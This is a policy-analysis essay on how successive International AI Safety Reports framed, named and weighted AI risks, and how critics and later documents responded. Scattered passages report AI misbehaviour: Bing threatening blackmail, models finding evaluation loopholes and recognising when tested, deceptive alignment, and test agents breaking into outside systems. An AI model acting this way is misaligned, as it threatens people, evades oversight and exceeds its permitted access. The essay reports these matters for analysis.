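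The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation based in Bangkok, criticised the UN panel's use of the word "divide" in its report. The panel had reported that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computers and that private firms produce 91% of notable models. The foundation argued that "divide" describes this concentrated power as a gap that training and literacy programmes could close. It also argued that by comparing countries, the panel hid the small group that benefits.

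Bengio's writers also used the word "divide" and also compared countries. Their entry on the divide puts "a few Western countries and China" on one side and low- and middle-income countries on the other. Companies appear in the next entry, on market concentration, which mainly discusses what happens if many hospitals or banks rely on a system that fails. Readers have to combine the two entries to reach the foundation's point that the same firms benefit from both the divide and market concentration.

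Describing a harm without naming who caused it is defensible for some harms. Thousands of employers, each acting reasonably, may together put translators out of work, and naming any one of them would be misleading. The omission is harder to defend for energy use, because a handful of firms build the largest data centres, and harder still for copyright, because particular companies copied particular books.

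Elsewhere, the Interim Report does name companies, noting that they often refuse independent auditors the access to models and data that a rigorous assessment needs. The reports are less direct about who decides what happens next. The 2025 key findings seem to answer the critics with the line "choices made by people determine its future", but they identify those people as "societies and governments", as does the 2024 summary. This may be because the report was written for governments, but the choices that Salvaggio wants named are made in companies.

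He offers the IPCC as a model of neutral science that still assigns responsibility, because it states year after year that human activity causes global warming. But this example supports less than he seems to want, since "human activity" doesn't name any oil company. An equivalent sentence about AI would attribute these harms to decisions by developers and the organisations that use their products. Bengio's team could have written that without recommending any policy.

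Bengio shares some of the concern about power. Speaking as a researcher and not as Chair in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he worried that people in AI safety overlook how companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and how politicians could use it to tighten their hold on office. Both editions have an entry on market concentration, but neither has one on a government's use of AI against its own citizens.

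### Risk and rights

Describing a harm as a "risk" encourages people to weigh its probability and severity, so a rare or mild harm counts for little and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A right, however, belongs to a particular person and does not depend on how common the violation is. Suppose a screening program rejects one applicant in a thousand because of her ethnic origin. A risk manager may regard that as a good error rate, but a human rights lawyer would ask what the employer owes her.

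Seoighe's second note belongs to this second way of thinking. A human rights assessment identifies in advance whose rights a system could infringe. The EU AI Act requires an assessment of this kind from public bodies, and some private ones, that deploy high-risk systems. The report's ban on policy recommendations does not explain why the writers left such assessments out. They described benchmarks, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) without telling any government to require them, and could have described rights assessments in the same way.

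Where the 2025 Report's summary sets out the thirteen risks, it uses the word "rights" only in connection with data and copyright. It treats authors and publishers as rights holders, but describes a biased system's refusal of a loan as a "discriminatory outcome". No section heading in the contents list mentions human rights either, so Seoighe's request had no visible effect on the structure of the next edition.

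The Interim Report defines safety broadly enough to include rights. Its glossary describes safety and security as "the protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population", though this refers to the population and not to the individual. Without using the language of rights, the report also discusses ways for people to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, which European data protection law already treats as rights.

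The writers may have avoided the language of rights because of their backgrounds. Most were computer scientists or researchers on AI policy, and both groups use the idea of risk. The record does not support the explanation that the Chair had to keep 30 governments content, among them China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which lists the protection of human rights among the matters that governments need to address. Having accepted that phrase in a diplomatic text in November 2023, they were unlikely to object to it in a scientific review six months later.

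### How many pages each harm received

Critics often say that AI safety as a field focuses on disasters that may never happen. The contents lists of the two editions allow a rough test of whether this is true of the report. The figures below count pages from the start of one section to the start of the next, so each could be off by a page.

| Section | Interim Report | 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
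| Biological weapons (and chemical, in 2025) | 2 | 9 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 |
| Bias | 2 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 |
| Environment | 1 | 11 |
| AI divide | 1 | 4 |
| Labour market | 3 | 9 |
| Whole chapter on risks | 27 | 96 |

In 2024 the sections on biological weapons and loss of control totaled five pages, and those on bias, privacy and the environment totaled four. In 2025 the totals were 19 and 24, and the environment section was the longest of the thirteen, a page longer than the one on loss of control. The chapter became about three and a half times as long, and most sections grew roughly in proportion, but the environment section grew elevenfold.

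In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio had already said that he wanted the next edition to discuss two topics in more detail, the environment and the global AI divide. The divide gained less than the environment did. Its section grew to four pages, roughly in proportion to the chapter as a whole, and covers a narrower subject than the 2024 entry did.

The page counts leave out the rest of the report, where the evidence is more mixed. The 2024 edition had a three-page section on technical approaches to fairness. The 2025 contents list shows six pages on technical methods for privacy and no section on fairness, though some of the fairness material may have moved into the longer section on bias.

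Present harms also come first. The key findings of 2025 describe the well-established harms one paragraph before the emerging ones, and the highlights of the 2024 summary follow a similar order, so a reader who stops halfway will have learned about the harms that have already happened. On this evidence, the complaint about misplaced attention is wrong about the 2025 Report, at least for general-purpose AI. The complaint about scope still holds, because the eight pages on bias mainly concern systems like chatbots and image generators.

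### Contributors who wanted more

Some of the people best placed to make these objections had helped write the report, and they mostly defended it while asking for more. In her 2024 article, Okolo presented the Interim Report as a case for wider cooperation and urged the UK to include governments, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South in the final version.

Okolo was harsher about the field. On 12 February 2025, two weeks after the release of the 2025 Report, which lists her as a writer, she introduced commentaries on AI safety from Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania in *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025). She wrote that discussions of AI safety had concentrated on "speculative existential risks" and played down present harms, and she called the summits exclusive. She did not mention the report, whose page counts do not fit her first criticism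 well. Her series was also meant to include work by Craig Ramlal on how mainstream safety strategies overlook the Caribbean, and by Ben Kereopa-Yorke on the "colonial misconceptions" in discussions of AI safety in Oceania.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, likewise describes the dominant discussion of AI safety as Western-centric. Its wording is so close to Okolo's that it probably comes from her article, which means it adds less support than an independent source would.

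Okolo was writing about the field as a whole, but one of her points applies to Bengio's report. According to Okolo, African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of the publications at AI conferences, and common tests of AI ability, such as the exam-style benchmark MMLU, measure languages and cultures outside the West poorly. The Interim Report committed to citing only high-quality sources, and one of its criteria was that a source had been "influential in the scientific community". This rule protects the report from weak evidence, but it also makes harm in Lagos or Manila less likely to appear, because few researchers there have had the chance to publish influential work on it. The 2025 Report still focused on published evidence but added reviewers, including the Certa Foundation in Rwanda, the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI, and Old Ways, New, an Indigenous-led consultancy in Australia.

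Pouget and colleagues are right, by number, that mostly high-income countries took part. By the World Bank's classification, 19 of the 30 countries that nominated panel members for the Interim Report were high-income. The other 11, which included India, Nigeria, Kenya, the Philippines and Rwanda, were more than a token presence, but their nominees advised on the scope and the drafts without writing any of the text.

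Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on an AI Bill of Rights, stayed on as a senior adviser and defended the project in public. At a panel on 20 February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), she described the 2026 Report as a "ground truth" that deliberately avoids prescribing policy. She also asked the audience to look beyond catastrophes to the loss of personal autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion, which she thought could together threaten democracy. By then the report covered discrimination, one of the subjects she was known for, only briefly, as Computer Weekly noted.

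## The objections that the wording understates or overstates the danger

Alondra Nelson asked her audience to look beyond catastrophes. Critics concerned about catastrophic risk worry instead that an official who works through thirteen risks will treat the loss of human control over AI as one item among many. Sceptics object to listing scenarios nobody has observed alongside scams and biased output.

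### The case that the wording is too mild

In the 2025 Report, loss of control is the third of three malfunctions, after unreliable answers and bias. A lawyer who cites a court case invented by an AI may be fined, whereas the chapter on loss of control mentions human extinction as a possible outcome. The contents list doesn't show this difference in severity, because the headings have the same form.

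Organisations that put catastrophe first arrange the subject differently. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter of March 2023, grades AI companies on safety. Its July 2026 grading had six categories, and companies did worst in existential safety, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute credited them for research into how models work and for provisions against loss of control, but thought these measures would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and its categories reflect that. But a category based on severity let it report that companies do worst where most is at stake, a finding that the International AI Safety Report's headings do not allow because they are based on causes.

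Bengio is also blunter when speaking for himself than in the reports he chaired. Slides posted by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology show that he summed up the Interim Report's conclusion as "uncertain timeline, dangerous AI could be soon" and added a "personal conclusion" beneath it. He wanted governments to agree on risk thresholds, prepare responses for when a system crosses one, and apply the precautionary principle, which the Interim Report had invoked in general terms, "especially" to large-scale misuse and loss of control. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk on the 2025 Report, he went through the three categories of risk and said he would talk "a lot more" about loss of control.

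The phrase "some experts" obscures how close these views are to the report itself. The 2025 chapter mentions that several hundred researchers and developers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, "including pioneers of the field" and the heads of three companies. That sentence omits that the report's Chair and two of its senior advisers, Hinton and Russell, had also signed. A critic worried about catastrophic risk could object that the omission weakens the warning, and a sceptic could object that readers do not learn there that the Chair, who had the last word on the chapter, had already taken a side.

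Placing extinction under loss of control may also lead some readers to dismiss the risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find "rogue" AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk for that reason. He sees the fundamental danger as the raw power that superintelligent systems would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. The 2025 report does note that a catastrophe could happen without loss of control, and refers readers to its sections on malicious use and market concentration, but only in the last sentence of a paragraph deep in the loss-of-control section.

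Neither edition gives a probability for loss of control. Improve the News' *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control* summarises the argument that companies should calculate the percentage risk of losing control of their systems, because only then will there be the political will to impose safety standards. On this view, the term "modest-likelihood" gives officials nothing to act on.

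### The defence of the milder wording

The International AI Safety Report was commissioned to summarise existing research, and there was little on loss of control. The 2025 report acknowledges that pathways from loss of control to catastrophe "have only been laid out in broad strokes". It adds that researchers had studied deceptive alignment, in which a system merely appears to do what its overseers want, mainly in artificial settings. Hinton's signature is evidence of what he believes, but presenting it as a finding would have gone beyond the research under review.

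The text also mentions severity. The writers compare a bad outcome to the way human control of the environment has threatened other species. They apply the evidence dilemma to loss of control, warning that waiting for clear evidence might leave too little time if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive alignment is common.

This defence is weaker for the summary, where severity appears only as the reason one of the three camps gives for paying attention. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that it would be bad enough to need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". If so, the summary could have marked some risks as potentially far worse than others without taking a side on how likely they are.

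The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control so broadly that a single severity label would not fit. It says that loss of control "would not necessarily be catastrophic" and repeats the Interim Report's comparison with computer viruses, but the entry also covers the end of humanity. Splitting the entry in two would have required a separate heading for extinction, which has the thinnest evidence in the chapter.

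### The case that the wording is too strong

Ciarán Seoighe objected to the tone of the Interim Report, which he called "excessively negative", more than to any particular risk. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie make a narrower objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which addresses the wider debate rather than the report. They argue that a focus on human extinction in the distant future may keep people from addressing the dangers AI poses to society today. Richards holds a research chair at Mila, Bengio's institute, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

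Applied to the report, their argument is that listing loss of control beside scams and biased output, in the same format, makes it look as well documented as those known harms. The word "malfunction" adds to this impression because people ordinarily use it for something that a product has already done.

The entry corrects that impression for anyone who reads it, since it states that the AI of the day could not cause loss of control. The key findings also separate established harms from emerging ones. But many people see only the headings, or a newspaper's version of them. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) picked one of the thirteen entries for its headline. A picture caption in the same article says the report pushed for tighter regulation, although the contributors recommended no policies. One article proves little about readers in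 general, and its headline may owe more to Bengio's remarks in Paris than to the report's text. It does show that a newspaper emphasized one risk over the others even though the report had not weighted them.

Both complaints are also common in debates that are not about the report. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety work, and to one the view that talk of a superintelligent uprising obscures present harms. Counts this small depend on whom the researchers happened to include.

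### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two contributors to the 2025 Report, later set out a sceptical position in full in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, whereas the report's contributors aimed only to describe the evidence.

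| Subject | 2025 Report | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | What AI can do is "a key contributor" | Mostly the way people and organisations deploy AI |
| Deliberate harm | Malicious use | Misuse |
| AI that escapes control | Loss of control, one of three malfunctions | Catastrophic misalignment, a "speculative" risk |
| Bias | A malfunction | A systemic risk |
| Acting under uncertainty | The evidence dilemma | Resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks |

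The two vocabularies can make the same chatbot's behavior look like different problems. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. The 2025 report, without naming Bing, treats the threat as misalignment that might foreshadow something worse. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Bing's erratic long conversations as a failure of testing, because the developers had evidently not expected anyone to chat for more than a few turns. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first directs readers' attention to future systems and the second to Microsoft's quality control.

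Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid impact.

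"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero because of the way organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the order literally and ignore traffic laws or steal. On the paper's account, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let such a system make important decisions. The paper treats deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers already test for.

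Narayanan and Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2025 Report, do not fit comfortably into any of its three camps on loss of control. Each camp holds a rough estimate of how likely that is, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has grounds for any estimate, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They come closest to the camp that finds loss of control implausible.

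"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. The systemic risks it lists include entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. The International AI Safety Report has no entry for the last two.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects six of the essay's theses. One is that people can separate out speculative risks and give them low priority. The group also disputes that cautious adoption will filter out dangerous systems, because in its view the boldest users set the pace. For example, hospitals deliberated at length over software for predicting sepsis, while individual doctors began asking ChatGPT about treatment plans. A chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update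 was withdrawn only briefly. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would overturn any present judgement about what AI cannot do. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, repeats some of these points with a further year's evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the AI Futures Project's reply "mostly talks past us". They gave little weight to AI self-improvement because they thought the main obstacles to powerful AI lay outside the systems, and better technical design would not remove those obstacles. They described a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. They also acknowledged that some readers had taken "normal" to mean mundane. They said "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have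 signalled their opposition to the superintelligence view. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, likened the phrase "AI as normal technology" to a bumper sticker and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

### Whether a list without weights is neutral

Critics concerned about catastrophic risk think the report's list of risks makes readers complacent, while sceptics think it alarms them. Both assume that an unranked list still influences readers. The argument for the list is that research does not support any particular ranking, so the honest course is to leave that judgement to readers, but whether this is neutral depends on how they respond.

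Suppose two officials, Anna and Ben, apply the Interim Report's definition of risk to four of the entries by multiplying probability and severity. The numbers below are invented. Severity is in arbitrary units, and the probabilities cover the next ten years.

| Entry | Severity | Anna's probability | Anna's result | Ben's probability | Ben's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
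| Bias | 60 | 100% | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Biological attack | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 1% | 200 |
| Loss of control | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1% | 10,000 |

Anna ranks scams first and loss of control last, while Ben ranks loss of control first and bias last. They agree about how severe each risk is and about the two documented harms, and differ only where the evidence is thin. The 2025 Report doesn't contradict either of them, since Anna can side with the experts who find loss of control implausible and Ben with those who see a modest likelihood of it.

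A third official with no estimates of her own might give the four entries equal attention, so loss of control would get 25%. It deserves about 5% by Anna's figures and about 97% by Ben's. For it to deserve 25% with Anna's figures for the other three entries, the chance of loss of control would have to be about 0.006%, six times her estimate. Anna will therefore find the unranked list alarmist and Ben will find it complacent, and each is right by their own figures.

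Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the probability columns, because they regard estimates of AI risk as personal judgments with no basis. Such estimates often vary by orders of magnitude, as Anna's and Ben's do. These are good reasons for a scientific review not to print them. But an official dividing a budget still has to give each danger some share, and without figures she will rely on something else, such as the order of the list or the morning's headlines.

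The multiplication also treats the harms as separate. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller failures reinforce each other until civilisation collapses for good. If she is right, some of the catastrophic risk belongs in the rows for lesser harms, where neither Anna nor Ben has counted it. The 2025 report mentions the distinction only in a diagram caption. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their change of emphasis roughly follows hers, though they doubt that accumulating harms would threaten humanity's existence.

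The missing weights hardly matter for some decisions, because Anna and Ben could both vote for the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor list several that would help whichever worldview is correct, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The 2026 Report's section on "societal resilience" gives similar examples, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and teaching media literacy, though its writers call current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

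They would probably disagree about whether companies may release their most powerful models for anyone to download. Ben would fear a dangerous system that nobody could recall. Anna, if she follows Narayanan and Kapoor, would fear that a ban would concentrate power in a few companies. The essay argues that compromise is unlikely to work on such questions, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. The unranked list of risks doesn't help an official decide, and if she weights the risks equally, she makes a choice that no expert in the report defended.

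### How the wording on loss of control has aged

The summary of January 2025 recorded "broad consensus" that current AI "lacks the capabilities" for loss of control. The chapter puts this more strongly: "Existing AI systems are not capable of undermining human control." A few paragraphs later, it reports that systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of some of the capabilities needed to evade oversight. "Current" referred to the models of December 2024, but officials kept consulting the text for another year, while companies released several new generations.

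By February 2026 the 2026 Report had reached much the same conclusion on narrower grounds. According to a press article reposted by a forum user, Paragone, it found that models had become better at undermining oversight, for example by finding loopholes in evaluations and recognising when they were being tested. Agents still could not act on their own long enough for loss of control to occur, but the time they could work alone was "lengthening rapidly". The 2025 Report had said broadly that the capabilities were missing, whereas the article identified this one obstacle. Bengio told Transformer at the launch that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

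Disclosures in July and August 2026 then showed that AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations, which neither company had intended. An intrusion that people can discover and stop does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, so "hypothetical" remains accurate for the complete scenario. The flat statement that AI systems cannot undermine human control is now much harder to defend, because the 2025 report lists offensive cyber capabilities and evading oversight among the capabilities that could allow them to do so.

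The disclosures also count against part of the sceptics' case. Restating their thesis in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed". But these agents did their damage during testing, before the checks that adoption is supposed to provide. Someone who shares their outlook could still call the episodes accidents caused by poorly isolated tests rather than by anything new about AI. The remedy would then be better isolation, and if break-ins continued despite it, that explanation would be harder to defend.

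## Who took up the words, and what the 2026 Report changed

After May 2024, ministers, researchers and lawmakers did not have to use Bengio's terms. They could call the AI systems the report covered "general-purpose AI", keep "frontier AI" or just write "AI", and they could sort the risks as they liked. Those who took up the report's words may have agreed with them, been indifferent, or found "general-purpose AI" convenient because the EU AI Act already defined something very like it. People who agree with a term usually stick to it and say why, while people who are indifferent mix it with others. If the Act made the term convenient, EU officials should have been the quickest to use it.

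### Summit statements

On 22 May 2024, five days after the Interim Report came out, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The statement uses "frontier AI" throughout and never uses "general-purpose". All 27 countries had nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, yet their ministers described the Interim Report as work on "the risks associated with frontier AI". The leaders who met the day before had also used the word "frontier". In their declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, they noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies had promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

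The ministers wrote "current and frontier AI" when they meant the full range of risks. They mostly kept "frontier" on its own for models that might cause severe harm, either by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons or by evading human oversight. The International AI Safety Report lost this distinction by using one term, "general-purpose AI", for both ordinary chatbots and the most capable models.

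The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 is much weaker evidence. Its title refers to "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence", and because it covered AI in general, the drafters had little need to choose between the two narrower terms. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries had signed, that the United States and the United Kingdom had not, and that the summit had sidelined the discussion of risks. AI's energy demand was on the agenda, however.

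Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) printed a draft dated 30 January, the day after the 2025 Report came out. In it, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" about the dangers of superintelligent AI to global security. The UK government also wanted more on national security, and gave that as one reason for not signing. These disputes were about which dangers to discuss, so changing the adjectives would not have settled them.

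### Research agendas and the UN panel

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explicitly follows the International AI Safety Report in limiting its subject to general-purpose AI, and repeats the Report's definition. It came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants. Euronews (2025) listed OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies present, and the United States and China among the countries.

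The contributors also had very different priorities. Rumman Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, runs public tests for bias and other faults in AI systems. Malo Bourgon's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless its development stops.

The shared term is not good evidence of agreement, because these people did not choose it independently. Bengio sat on the planning committee, and Sören Mindermann, one of the writing coordinators, listed the International AI Safety Report among his affiliations. Song and colleagues also made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others, and said they only wanted to avoid confusion. That was a reason to pick some definition, though not necessarily the report's, which was already available.

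They grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, rather than under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This was sensible for a research agenda, because one method, such as monitoring a model's output, may detect both fraud and malfunctions.

A second conference led to a new edition in July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It kept the definition, noting that self-driving cars fall outside it. But its executive summary uses "Frontier AI systems" at the start and "general-purpose AI" at the end, apparently for the same thing. For policymakers, it sorted the research into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss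 of control. There is no heading for discrimination or job losses.

The United Nations used neither term when it set up its own scientific panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, asks 40 experts for yearly assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of non-military artificial intelligence. The mandate therefore covers both the narrow systems and the benefits that Bengio's team had left out. Plain "artificial intelligence" was easier for everyone to accept because the phrase excludes nobody's concern.

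Bengio became co-chair of this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa, but the panel did not use his three categories. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it arranged its findings in seven domains, including economic implications; "human rights, information and democracy"; and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. These headings group effects by the area of life affected, so a reader can find the material on human rights without first deciding whether a violation was a malfunction.

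The panel did keep the idea behind the evidence dilemma, warning that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* uses the words "general-purpose models" in a sentence about American and Chinese companies, but that sentence is a paraphrase, so the phrase may be the news agency's rather than the panel's.

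### Where "frontier" stayed

Companies kept the older term, "frontier AI". The second Key Update, which the UK government published in November 2025, counts at least 12 companies with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks", more than twice as many as at the start of that year. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Each framework states which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what precautions it will take if a model shows them. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that act by themselves. The Update describes the frameworks as plans for each company's "most capable general-purpose models". It had to add "most capable" because "general-purpose", unlike "frontier", doesn't imply it.

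A law meant to bind a few large AI companies has to specify which companies it covers, whereas the International AI Safety Report could leave this vague because nobody would be fined under it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It also defines "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also regulates the developers of frontier models.

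On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute supplies part of the report's secretariat, and has done so under its new name since the Key Updates. The report kept "Safety" in its title, but its next edition also dropped bias.

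### Agreement, indifference or convenience

The evidence for agreement rests on Singapore, where some of the same people wrote both documents and declined to defend the definition. Convenience explains little of the term's use outside Europe and not all of its use within Europe. On 22 May 2024, the day after EU member states gave the AI Act their final approval, the EU's representative in Seoul endorsed a text about frontier AI. Singapore's researchers may have drawn on the Act, since they shortened the term to "GPAI", an abbreviation common in writing about the Act, but they named Bengio's report as their source.

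Most of the record is consistent with people not caring which term they used. Officials and researchers switched between "general-purpose" and "frontier" within a page, evidently expecting readers to think of the same few products either way. Critics such as Pouget and colleagues complained about the scope but did not ask for a return to "frontier". This could mean that Bengio's team had found a word that no side could reject, or that few people had noticed the change. Where the word had practical consequences, as in company frameworks and state laws, drafters chose "frontier".

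### The Key Updates of late 2025

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio's team published in October 2025 between the two full editions, kept the term "general-purpose AI" but not the three categories of risk. It covers "several critical risks" on which substantial new evidence had appeared, under five headings: biological risk, cyber offence and defence, AI companions, labour market risks, and monitoring and controllability.

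The January 2025 report had no separate entry for AI companions, which are chatbots built for a lasting personal relationship with the user. By October, some services reported tens of millions of active users, and the update cited concerns about emotional dependence and reports of self-harm. The update has no headings for bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, but this alone proves little, because a short paper on recent developments has to leave things out.

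The November text on safeguards describes technical measures as preventing misuse, for example by training a model to refuse a dangerous request, and malfunctions, for example by detecting factual errors. The source sentence does not mention systemic risks, the third category.

### "Emerging risks" in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform "a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". It then narrows its scope to the most capable of these systems and to "emerging risks", defined as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The definition of risks thus brought the Bletchley summit's word "frontier" back into the scope. The 2024 and 2025 editions had also concentrated on the most capable systems, but had covered more or less any harm from general-purpose AI.

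The 2026 Report is still inconsistent about biological models. Early in the first chapter, it contrasts general-purpose AI with systems specialised for "one specific function or domain", but a few lines later its table of general-purpose systems includes AlphaFold 3 and several other models that work only on biological data. A note explains that these count because people can adapt them to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The 2025 Report had the same contradiction between its introduction and its glossary.

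In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say with whom. His two reasons were that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN panel. The introduction explains the first reason in terms of the evidence dilemma, which is worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest". Bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, are listed in a footnote as topics outside the new scope.

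The 2026 Report uses "emerging" differently from the January 2025 Report. In the 2025 key findings, the word described the evidence for a risk, and scams were among the harms already well established. The 2026 Report lists scams as an emerging risk and acknowledges that some of the risks on that list are "already materialising, with documented harms".

Some of the risks that the 2026 Report kept do not obviously arise at the frontier. The second Key Update reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Energy use and copyright, which the Report dropped, are closely tied to the frontier, because the companies that train the largest models build the largest data centres and need enormous amounts of text. The definition therefore does not explain by itself why the Report kept fraud and dropped the environment.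 Bengio's other reason, the division of labour with the UN, explains this better.

Pouget and colleagues had recommended much the same division in August 2024. The drawback was that the UN panel released its preliminary report only in July 2026, so for five months the series had dropped several subjects that the panel had not yet reported on. The preliminary report did address some of them. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* mentions human rights, social systems and the environment among the risks the report covers.

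### What Bengio's team kept, renamed and dropped

The 2026 Report has eight entries where the 2025 Report had thirteen.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed |
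| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Renamed |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed |
| Malfunctions | Bias | None | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Renamed |
| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | None | Dropped |
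| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | None | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | None | Risks to human autonomy | Added |
| Outside the categories | Impact of open-weight models on AI risks | Open-weight models | Moved to the chapter on risk management |

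The 2026 Report kept the three categories, and its executive summary still introduces the risks with them, but their shares are now very unequal. Malicious use still has all four of its entries and fills half of the 52-page chapter, while systemic risks shrank from six entries to two. Removing privacy and copyright made systemic risks a more consistent category, since parts of both had belonged elsewhere. The Report also kept the name "systemic risks", with another footnote on the term's different meaning in the EU AI Act.

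Most of the new titles change little, but "Criminal activity" widens an entry about fake content to cover crimes such as fraud and blackmail. "Labour market impacts" is more neutral than "risks", which suits an entry that reports no effect on overall employment so far and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers.

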